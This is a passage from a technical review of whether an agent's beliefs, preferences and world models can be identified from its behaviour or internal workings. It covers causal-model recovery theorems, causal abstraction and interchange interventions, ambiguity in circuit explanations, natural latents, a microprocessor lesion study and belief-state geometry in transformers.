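Such a table would be small if it covered only the few dozen goals that the recovery algorithm uses for each transition. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so an agent that was competent at all of them would need a more compact method than a table. This argument is reasonable, but it is about storage and isn't part of the theorem. To find a representation, an observer needs access to the agent's internals, such as the activations in which researchers have looked for belief states.

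An agent may also know more than its behaviour reveals. If it has an accurate model but plans badly, it won't meet the standard of competence, and the algorithm may fail to recover that model.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who knows what an agent believes about one environment may still be unable to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* measures this uncertainty under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent maximizes a known utility according to a causal model, and it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the observed environment are exactly right.

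The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and a blood-pressure variable Z is 1 for some of them and 0 for the others:

| Type | Z | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

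The observer sees the treatment, the result and Z, but not the patient's type. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes treatment 1.

Now the hospital gives everyone a second drug that sets Z to 1. Types 1 and 4 already had that value, so nothing changes for them. But nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond to either treatment when Z is 1. The paper gives two causal models that both fit all the observations. In one, treatment 1 cures 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40 per cent and treatment 0 cures 80 per cent. The AI could hold either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will prescribe.

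The possible range follows from the table. Types 1 and 4 contribute 0.4 to the overall recovery rate under treatment 1 and 0.2 under treatment 0. The other three types make up 0.6 of the patients. Treatment 1 does worst if all of them recover only with treatment 0, which makes its advantage 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Treatment 0 does worst if all of them recover only with treatment 1, which makes its advantage 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Either treatment could be the worse one in the AI's model, so the observer can't rule out either.

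A prediction is possible when the new condition was already common. Suppose 80 per cent of patients had Z = 1 to begin with, and treatment 1 cured all of them while treatment 0 cured half. These patients would give treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4. The remaining 20 per cent could reduce it by at most 0.2, so the observer could be sure that the AI would prescribe treatment 1.

Weaker assumptions widen the bounds of −0.4 and −0.8. If the AI's beliefs about the observed environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the paper estimates bounds of −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, which is present in at least 90 per cent of the cases that doctors count as recoveries, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but the observer doesn't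 know what, both bounds are −1 and the AI's past behaviour doesn't help.

Observing the agent under more conditions narrows the bounds. An experimenter who could give the second drug to some patients and watch the AI treat them would have the answer directly. This is why the 2024 theorem requires competence under so many interventions. An observer can recover a causal model because the agent has already shown what it does when someone changes the variables. Knowing about the causal structure also helps, for instance knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once a third variable is taken into account.

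### Perceived harm and fairness

The same paper considers what an agent believes about the harm and unfairness of its own decisions. Both involve a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which no record of behaviour contains.

A treatment harms a patient, on the paper's definition, if the patient would have been better off with a default treatment. Suppose the medical AI prescribes treatment 1 and the default is treatment 0. The observer knows the overall recovery rates of 60 and 40 per cent, but no patient receives both treatments. Perhaps everyone whom treatment 0 would cure also recovers with treatment 1, and the AI believes that it harms nobody. Or perhaps everyone whom treatment 1 fails would have recovered with treatment 0, and the AI believes that it harms 40 per cent of its patients. Recovery rates alone allow anything in between. (The general formula printed in the paper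 gives a harm of 1 when both treatments cure everyone, although the harm is then 0 by definition. It probably contains a slip, but the range from 0 to 40 per cent follows from the definition.)

Behaviour is even less informative about fairness. The paper calls a decision fair to members of a group if, in the agent's model, they would have done equally well on average had they belonged to another group. Suppose 60 per cent of the women who receive a treatment recover. The agent may believe that none of them would have recovered as men, or that all of them would have, so the gap it perceives between their recovery rate as men and as women could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. Whatever the agent does, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never show from behaviour alone that the agent means to be unfair by this standard, or that it believes its decisions are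 even close to fair.

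## Theorems on what an agent's internal parts mean

Someone who can see an agent's whole algorithm doesn't have to infer its mechanism from behaviour, but still has to decide which part, if any, holds the agent's beliefs and which holds its preferences.

### Reassigning the tags

The three-module watering robot stores probabilities of dry soil (0.9 after "dry", 0.2 after "damp") and penalties (1 for a thirsty plant, 0.4 for wasted water). Suppose an observer labels the penalty module "beliefs" and the probability module "preferences".

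On this account, the sensor changes what the robot wants but not what it believes. The robot always gives dry soil odds of 1 to 0.4, a probability of about 0.71. After a "dry" reading, it cares nine times as much about a thirsty plant as about wasted water, and after a "damp" reading, it cares four times as much about wasted water as about a thirsty plant. The third module still multiplies the same pairs of numbers, and their order doesn't affect the result, so every step of the calculation fits the swapped tags as well as the original ones.

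This swap is one of several that Armstrong describes. In his diagram of an agent, observations feed both the beliefs and the preferences, and both feed the action selector, so swapping the two tags leaves the diagram unchanged. In the robot, only one module receives the reading, so an observer could rule out the swap by assuming that observations never affect preferences. Armstrong keeps the arrow from observations to preferences because he doesn't want the method to fail on a real agent that has one stray connection or two modules sharing a memory.

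Armstrong labels one module "Tuna" to show that if a tag is only a word, any word can serve as one. He also redraws the boundaries, so that a new "module" contains pieces of several old ones. A weak structural assumption excludes both moves by having the observer fix the diagram in advance and accept only tags that fit it.

Another reassignment does fit the diagram. The observer shrinks "beliefs" and "preferences" to two wires that pass signals along unchanged, and tags the rest of the robot "action selection". This account has all three tags and all the arrows, but it attributes to the robot no belief about soil and no aversion to waste. Armstrong points out that it is also simpler than the reasonable account, because it doesn't have to specify the boundaries between the three modules. This account is the white-box counterpart of the planner that ignores its reward. The other two degenerate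 pairs correspond to a preference module that contains almost everything, attached to a tiny action selector.

### Swapping values between two runs

One reason to attach a tag to a part is the part's causal role, meaning what affects it and what it affects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal roles to define when a physical system, such as a brain or a neural network, implements an algorithm. They describe both the system and the algorithm as causal models, which are lists of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. One map, τ, translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H. A second map, ω, translates interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

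$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, intervening in the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In the simplest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap.

Their example is a circuit with four binary inputs. The variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A small network can do the same job. Its first hidden layer has four units, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two add up to d₁, which is 0 if the first pair of inputs match and 1 if they differ, and the last two add up to d₂ in the same way. The later layers compute

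$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big),$$

which is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. (The minus sign before 0.99 is essential. With a plus sign, y would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, and the network would disagree with the circuit.) The map sets B₁ to 1 when the first two units are equal, B₂ to 1 when the last two are equal, and C to 1 when y is 0.

To test the map, a researcher swaps a value between two runs:

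1. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the circuit has B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. The four units hold 0, 0, 0 and 1, and y is 0.01.
2. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the circuit has B₁ = 0, and the first two units hold 1 and 0.
3. The researcher runs the first input again, but overwrites B₁ in the circuit with 0, and the first two units in the network with 1 and 0. In the circuit, B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so C is 1. In the network, d₁ and d₂ are now both 1, so y is 0, which the map also translates as C = 1.

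With sixteen possible inputs for each run, there are 256 such swaps for B₁ and another 256 for B₂. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree, and here it is 100 per cent for both variables. A probe could show that the activations contain B₁, but the swaps also show that the network uses it.

The algorithm itself can still be divided into variables in more than one way. For example, we can replace B₂ with a variable D that is 1 whenever the final answer is 1. B₁ and D together determine B₂, so no information is lost, but the output now depends on D alone. Geiger and colleagues show that two descriptions like these translate into each other exactly and differ only in which interventions count as elementary. Holding B₁ fixed is an elementary intervention in the first description, but in the second it also changes the rule for D.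 Choosing between the descriptions is like choosing coordinates for a linear system.

Swaps can't distinguish the two sets of tags either, because both describe the same arithmetic. Suppose someone takes the 0.2 that a module of the watering robot produced on a damp morning and writes it into that module on a dry one. The robot waits. An observer who calls the module "beliefs" concludes that the robot now thinks the soil is damp, and one who calls it "preferences" concludes that the robot now minds waste more. Both observers would have predicted that it waits.

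### Competing explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, which is small enough for a computer to check every subnetwork.

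They first looked for circuits, subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, 45,543 in all. They then searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables in every swap. They found 159 ways to match the variables to units, including some for each algorithm.

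The larger figure overstates the disagreement. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 interpretations. In some, a second-layer unit computes "P or Q", and in others it computes just "P", where P means that the inputs are not both 1 and Q means that both are 0. P is true whenever Q is, so the two gates give the same value on every input. If we merge the interpretations that differ only in this way, six remain.

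Those six conflict in substance. The same unit can represent "the inputs are not both 1" or "the inputs differ", depending on where the observer puts the boundary between its low and high activations. Swaps can distinguish some rival interpretations that ordinary inputs cannot. For example, if a swap made Q true while P was false, "P or Q" would be true and "P" false. But the 159 placements had already passed the swap test.

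As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks of one size on up to six logic gates at once, and the number of valid explanations fell significantly as they added gates, until the fourth. A large model that uses most of its capacity might therefore have fewer explanations than its size suggests. But a bigger network that they trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that all these networks are far from language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

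Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts didn't single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They defend having several explanations on pragmatic grounds, since physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities and make the same predictions. This defence is reasonable if the goal is to predict or control a network, but it doesn't help identify which variables the network contains.

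### Maps of unlimited complexity

In large networks, one piece of information is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore transform a layer's activations with an invertible function, called the alignment map, swap some of the transformed numbers, and then transform the layer back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine what happens if this map can be arbitrarily complex.

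They prove that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, as long as the swapped values are ones that real inputs can produce. The theorem has five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- no two inputs give the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it;
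- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second condition explains why the result is possible. If a layer's activations identify the input, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can find the input, look up the value the algorithm's variable would have, and, after a swap, supply activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. The map then implements the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network computes. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

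The second and third conditions can fail. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely meet the second condition before training if their numbers have unlimited precision. They also note that a known bottleneck in the output layer of language models can make some outputs impossible, although all outputs still seem reachable in practice.

Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. One task is to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. With a flexible alignment map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models (a family of open language models) before training, when their weights were still random. It also matched two small trained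 models that never learned the task, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

In another experiment, a small network compared two pairs of vectors, much like the four-input circuit. With linear maps, the swap accuracy fell in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer held the two comparisons there in an accessible form. But the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were non-linear, so the conclusion about where the network keeps its variables depended on the type of map.

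The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences, the learned map had low swap accuracy. An algorithm that copies the first vector matched the small network at most about 50 per cent of the time, whichever map was used. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

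### Whether linear maps are a fair restriction

The theorem no longer applies if we allow only linear alignment maps, which can rotate a layer's activations but can't contain a lookup table. Researchers who accept this restriction rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations.

Sutter and colleagues have some evidence in favour of linear maps. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance, while the most complex map was almost perfect from the start. This makes linear maps look more faithful to the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part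 of the task too. Other researchers have found concepts that networks seem to encode non-linearly, and there is no obvious reason why a network that computes non-linear functions would store everything in a linear form.

High swap accuracy under linear maps can't justify allowing only linear maps, because those swaps test only for linear encodings. Testing maps on new kinds of input avoids this problem. A researcher can fit a map of any form on some names and test it on others, where a map that has memorized the names will fail. This seems a better basis for choosing maps than linearity alone, but the result depends on how different the new inputs are. For example, the flexible maps for random networks worked on new sentences with familiar names.

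Even if restricting the maps to linear ones were justified, many explanations would remain. Méloux and colleagues swapped the values of individual units without transforming them, which is the simplest linear map, so the restriction would not rule out any of their 159 placements.

### Circularity in tests for world models

Researchers also use interventions to argue that a network has a world model. They find activations that seem to represent the state of the world, such as the position in a board game. Then they change those activations and check whether the network acts as if the position had changed.

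Richens and colleagues worry that this test may require researchers to assume what they are trying to establish. To expect the right change in behaviour, researchers have to assume that the agent acts competently when someone changes the state it represents. But according to the 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent that stays competent under enough interventions must already have a causal model.

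The worry is serious if a researcher assumes the competence instead of measuring it. A test that measures it is informative, because the network might have ignored the change or responded at random. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have no world model or may plan badly with the one it has, or the researcher may have changed the wrong activations.

Richens and colleagues also point out that a researcher who trains a probe or a map with labelled examples adds their own knowledge. The world model might then be in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each. The Pythia models with random weights are a clear case, because the names algorithm can only have come from the map and its training data.

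### Assumptions about how preferences behave

Armstrong's remedy is to make the concept of preference so rich that only something that is clearly a preference can fit it. His main example is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so an observation should have less impact on the preference module than on the belief module, with impact perhaps measured in bits of information.

The watering robot satisfies this assumption with its original tags. If "dry" and "damp" readings are equally common and independent from one day to the next, the module with the probabilities takes in one bit every morning and the module with the penalties takes in none. The assumption excludes the swapped tags because they would give the robot preferences that change daily and beliefs that never change. It still allows some versions in which the action selector absorbs the rest. For example, an observer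 could draw the "preferences" boundary around a wire whose signal never changes, since no module could change more slowly. Ruling this out requires another assumption, such as that altering the preference module can reverse some of the robot's choices.

People provide exceptions to the rule about slow change. Someone may believe all their life that ice is cold, but want lunch only until they have eaten it. The rule is better understood as a tendency. To check it, researchers would need a measure of change that applies to both kinds of module, a set of agents whose tags they know on other grounds, and a count of how often the rule picks the right tags. Agents with purpose-built modules could provide the known tags, but the rule might do well on them only because their designers had it in mind. For people, the known tags would have to come from human judgement, so a successful check would show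 that the rule agrees with how people use the words.

Armstrong accepts this dependence. In his view, observation can provide at most white-box knowledge, and someone has to supply the rest explicitly. For humans he suggests many more assumptions, such as that a red face and shouting indicate anger, or that a sudden change of preferences usually accompanies a personal crisis. He hopes a few of these would be enough for an algorithm to work out the rest of human psychology. But he admits that beliefs, preferences and biases may be so entangled that even many examples wouldn't separate them.

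### Preferences as an onlooker's summary

All this assumes that the algorithm contains something to tag. The commenter who doubted this under Armstrong's post wrote preferences as a function f(a, b, c, …) of the algorithm's variables, where f exists only in the onlookers' minds. Suppose a robot's code consists of a sensor reading, a probability of dry soil, and the rule "water if the probability is above 0.286". An onlooker who assumes a penalty of 1 for leaving a dry plant unwatered can calculate a penalty of 0.4 for wasting water (since 0.4/1.4 is about 0.286), even though 0.4 appears nowhere in the code.

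Another commenter answered that any model of an agent is in some observer's head. The first commenter then added that anyone could write a program with the same behaviour that calculates "preferences" and immediately deletes them. A variable with the right value is therefore not enough to show that the agent has a preference, because the variable may have no effect on the agent's actions.

Armstrong accepted that preferences are an interpretation, but replied that they might still turn out to be a natural abstraction once people put enough effort into defining them. He also draws no sharp line between an algorithm's structure and its meaning, because each additional requirement on the structure leaves fewer meanings that fit.

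Causal abstraction gives his answer some support. An intervention can test a preference even if the preference isn't a separate line of code. Someone could change the threshold from 0.286 to 0.5, which corresponds to a waste penalty of 1, and check that the robot behaves accordingly on every reading. The deleted variable would fail this test because changing it has no effect. But the test requires a choice of f, and Sutter and colleagues show that an unrestricted choice can find any algorithm in a network. Whether the preference is "in" the robot therefore depends on which functions the observer allows.

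### Natural latents

Another approach looks for natural latents, which are hidden variables that different observers would have to share. If two people predict the same things using different concepts, one person's concepts might not translate into the other's at all. Levine raises this problem for the world models that researchers recover from behaviour, since such a model has to be expressed in somebody's variables, and he presents natural latents as a first answer.

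Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers who agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each observer explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, or latent, of their own. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
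- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to determine Λ.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are month-long records of the soil in two pots in the same room. If each record alone reveals whether the heating was on, and the pots otherwise vary independently, the state of the heating is a natural latent. A second observer might explain the connection between the records with a more detailed variable, such as the state of the heating together with the colour of the curtains. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the state of the heating is a function of the second observer's variable if that variable satisfies mediation, meaning that the two records are independent given the variable. This is because such a variable must account for all the information the records share, which includes the state of the heating.

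They also prove the converse, that among latents that satisfy mediation, only the natural ones are certain to translate. The second observer could use the entire record of either pot, X₁ or X₂, as a hidden variable, because the two records are independent given either one. A latent that is certain to be a function of the second observer's variable must therefore be a function of each record separately, which is the redundancy condition.

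Two observers who both have natural latents can translate in both directions. The theorems also hold approximately, with errors measured as the uncertainty that remains about one variable when the other is known.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which a latent meets only one condition. Someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The coin's bias satisfies mediation, because the two batches are independent once the bias is known. But neither batch determines the bias exactly, and for a nearly fair coin an estimate from one batch is typically off by about 0.016. The majority side is almost redundant, because if every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches have different majorities only about 2 per cent of the time. Any hidden variable that explains the connection between the batches therefore nearly determines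 the majority side, but it need not determine the exact bias.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine the same value with certainty and are independent given that value. Approximate ones are more common in practice. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because any large region of the gas reveals it, and distant regions are independent once it is known.

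The same conditions could apply to preferences. Let X₁ and X₂ be records of the watering robot's choices in two houses. Suppose either record is enough to work out the ratio of the robot's penalties, and the ratio explains everything the records have in common. Then any observer who could explain what the records have in common would have a variable that determines the ratio. This would partly answer the objection about onlookers, because the ratio would not depend on one onlooker's way of describing the robot.

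It would not determine which tag is correct. An observer who thinks the robot wants to waste water and always fails has a variable that determines the same ratio, and translates it by changing the sign. The theorems also don't limit how complicated the translation is, so it could be as complicated as the maps that match an algorithm to a random network.

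## Experiments on small systems whose inner workings are known

The theorems describe what an observer could recover with exact data and correct assumptions. Experiments on systems with a known structure test how well practical methods work. A method that fails on these systems is unlikely to do better on a brain or a large model, which is harder to study. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on those harder systems, partly because the researchers may have used some of what they already knew about the structure to get the result.

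### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the processor of an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of an animal.

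An electrical engineering student can explain this chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves numbers between small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods would lead someone towards this description.

They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Such a transistor belongs to a part such as an adder, which one game needs while starting up and another doesn't. A researcher who saw only the test results might wrongly conclude that some transistors are devoted to Donkey Kong.

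The other analyses had similar problems:

| Analysis | What it suggested | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types, such as ones that store a value and ones that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Some transistors are "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
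| Correlating pairs of transistors | Transistors act almost independently | Activity across 64 transistors is far from independent |
| Averaging activity within regions | Each region has its own rhythms, much like a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps to predict another's activity (Granger causality) | A map of influences between regions, partly correct | In Pitfall, the influence of one register, the accumulator, on the others |
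| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording had almost unlimited access, so a lack of data can't explain these results. Their choice of behaviour explains some of them. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, and they suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. The lesion experiments also recorded only whether a game started. Jonas and Kording think the right hypothesis about the chip's structure would be fairly easy to test, but none of the analyses produced one. To test whether a group of transistors was an adder, for example, someone could set its inputs and check the sum.

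The study has no score for understanding, and its conclusion depends on what Jonas and Kording consider a satisfying explanation. Several of the methods answered narrower questions correctly. Jonas and Kording also call their tools "classic" and say that newer ones might do better.

### Choosing the right architecture from recorded responses

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well their activations predict recordings from animal brains. If the best network has recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into earlier processing, they may conclude that the brain has them too. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) questioned this inference in *System Identification of Neural Systems* after finding that very different networks predicted recordings from macaques about equally well. In three of the four visual areas they examined, the standard deviation of the scores was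 below 0.03.

To see whether the ranking method was at fault, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a known network, using each of six architectures in turn as the target. Three were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), which apply the same small filters across an image. The others were a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer, which relies on attention, and an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. They showed each target 3,200 images of synthetic objects, recorded 3,000 units in each layer, and compared the recordings with all six candidates. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually trained from a different random start.

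They compared the networks in two ways. In linear regression, they predicted each target unit from a weighted sum of the units in one layer of the candidate. The score was the correlation between predicted and real responses to images left out of the fitting, and they took the median over the units. Their other measure was centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}.$$

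X and Y hold the responses of the candidate and the target, with one row per image, one column per unit, and each column's mean subtracted. ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of responses is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

With regression, the right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. When the target was ResNet18, for instance, the recurrent network CORnet-S sometimes scored highest, which would have led a neuroscientist to conclude wrongly that the target had recurrent connections. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target tested, though some wrong ones came close. Recording every unit instead of 3,000 per layer made the margin large.

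The choice of images also affected how clearly the right architecture outscored the wrong ones. Han and colleagues measured this with an identifiability index, which is the difference between the right architecture's score and the average score of the wrong ones, divided by the sum of the two. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, would give an index of 0.14. The index was higher for objects and natural photographs than for textures and noise. But the texture set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000, which may explain part of the difference.

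In practice no candidate will match a brain in every detail, so Han and colleagues also asked whether the scores could at least distinguish convolution from attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. The two classes' scores overlapped heavily. With CKA, for example, the classes did not differ significantly on seven layers of a convolutional target, ResNet34, or on seven layers of a transformer target. They also noticed that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

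Work since 2023 has improved on this in some respects. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that CKA and some related measures reliably distinguish families of models. Careful choice of images also helps. Han and colleagues had proposed stimuli designed to separate rival architectures, and *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) tested "controversial" images, on which the candidate models disagree. In simulations, these images identified the true model more often than random images did, for all three kinds of stimulus in the study.

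Behaviour alone is a less reliable guide to internal structure. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used one network to simulate people's judgements about which of several pictures was the odd one out, then fitted every candidate network to the simulated judgements. The network that produced the data did not always fit best.

### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for beliefs inside transformers they had trained on data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol, or token, at each move. The best way to predict the next token is to keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

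Their simplest illustration is a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, named after the token that comes next. Someone who starts reading at a random point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, the process was probably in S₁, but it could have been in S_R, which emits a 1 half the time. The process has since moved on one step, so the reader now gives S_R a probability of 2/3 and S₀ a probability of 1/3. In general, a belief η (a row of probabilities) becomes

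$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

after token x. The entry in row i and column j of T^(x) is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. After "01", the reader knows that the random digit is next. After "10", the reader gives S₀ and S₁ a probability of one half each. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one in four chance of being 0 in the second. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a transformer to represent the whole belief, even though it is trained only to predict the next token. This was a hypothesis, because a transformer can access earlier tokens and might not need to keep the distinction.

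For their main test, the researchers used Mess3, a process with three hidden states. An observer's possible beliefs about the current state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3's tokens and recorded the 64 activations in the last layer of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They then fitted the true beliefs as weighted sums of these activations, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal.

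A linear fit can produce a pattern that isn't in the data, so the researchers added three controls. When they fitted the linear map on 20 per cent of the inputs, the fractal still appeared in the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. In copies of the network saved during training, the fractal emerged gradually, so it didn't come from the network's random starting weights.

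Tests on Mess3 can't show whether a transformer represents beliefs or only next-token predictions, though, because the two are linear functions of each other. Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, many with the same next-token prediction. No single layer of the transformer represented these beliefs well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the fitted points agreed closely with distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and poorly with distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

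We can't tell from a good fit which hidden states are real, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same tokens. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal model. But even among minimal models, two will fit the activations equally well if one's beliefs are weighted sums of the other's. Kalman found the same freedom to change coordinates in linear systems.

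Later studies examined how transformers compute these beliefs. Bayes' rule processes tokens one at a time, while attention combines them in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) modifies the equations to account for this parallel processing, and the modified equations predict the attention pattern and the geometry of the representations in detail. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the work to data that combine several independent processes. A transformer trained on such data represents each process in a separate subspace, roughly at right angles to the others, even when it has spare dimensions.

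### Reading a belief and overwriting it

Like any probe, the linear fit can't show whether the network uses the belief. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the transformer used these representations for Bayesian updating.

An intervention can test whether a network's predictions depend on the beliefs encoded in its activations. Suppose a transformer trained on a repeating cycle of 0, 1 and a random binary digit has just read a single 1. It should give the next token a 2/3 chance of being 0. If it had read a 0 instead, that chance would be 1/3. A researcher can find the part of the activations that encodes the belief after a 1 and overwrite it with the belief after a 0. If the prediction moves from 2/3 to 1/3, the rest of the network relies on that part. If the prediction doesn't change, the belief was readable there but the network was using something else.

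Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, applied this kind of test to a transformer trained to predict two simple agents, each of which receives the other's output as input. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each agent, with R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. The transformer's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way from their original values to those implied by the edited beliefs. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions. The method didn't work on every process they tried.

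Separate beliefs need far fewer dimensions than a joint one. If each agent has three hidden states and the second has three possible outputs, a joint belief needs 26 dimensions, while the two separate beliefs together need 10. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process can be described as two agents in feedback. So finding two separate beliefs in a network is evidence about how the network organizes its predictions, but it doesn't prove that two agents produced the data.

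*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for claims about hidden states. The states a researcher attributes to a transformer must predict transitions in new data, and intervening on a state must produce the effect specific to that state. The benchmark also compares each trained network with an untrained one, which is a useful control because flexible maps can fit random networks well.

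### Maze agents trained on two goals in turn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's goals from its training. Their experiment is part of developmental cognitive interpretability, a research programme that describes an agent with a few quantities, such as how much it values each kind of object, and models how training changes them.

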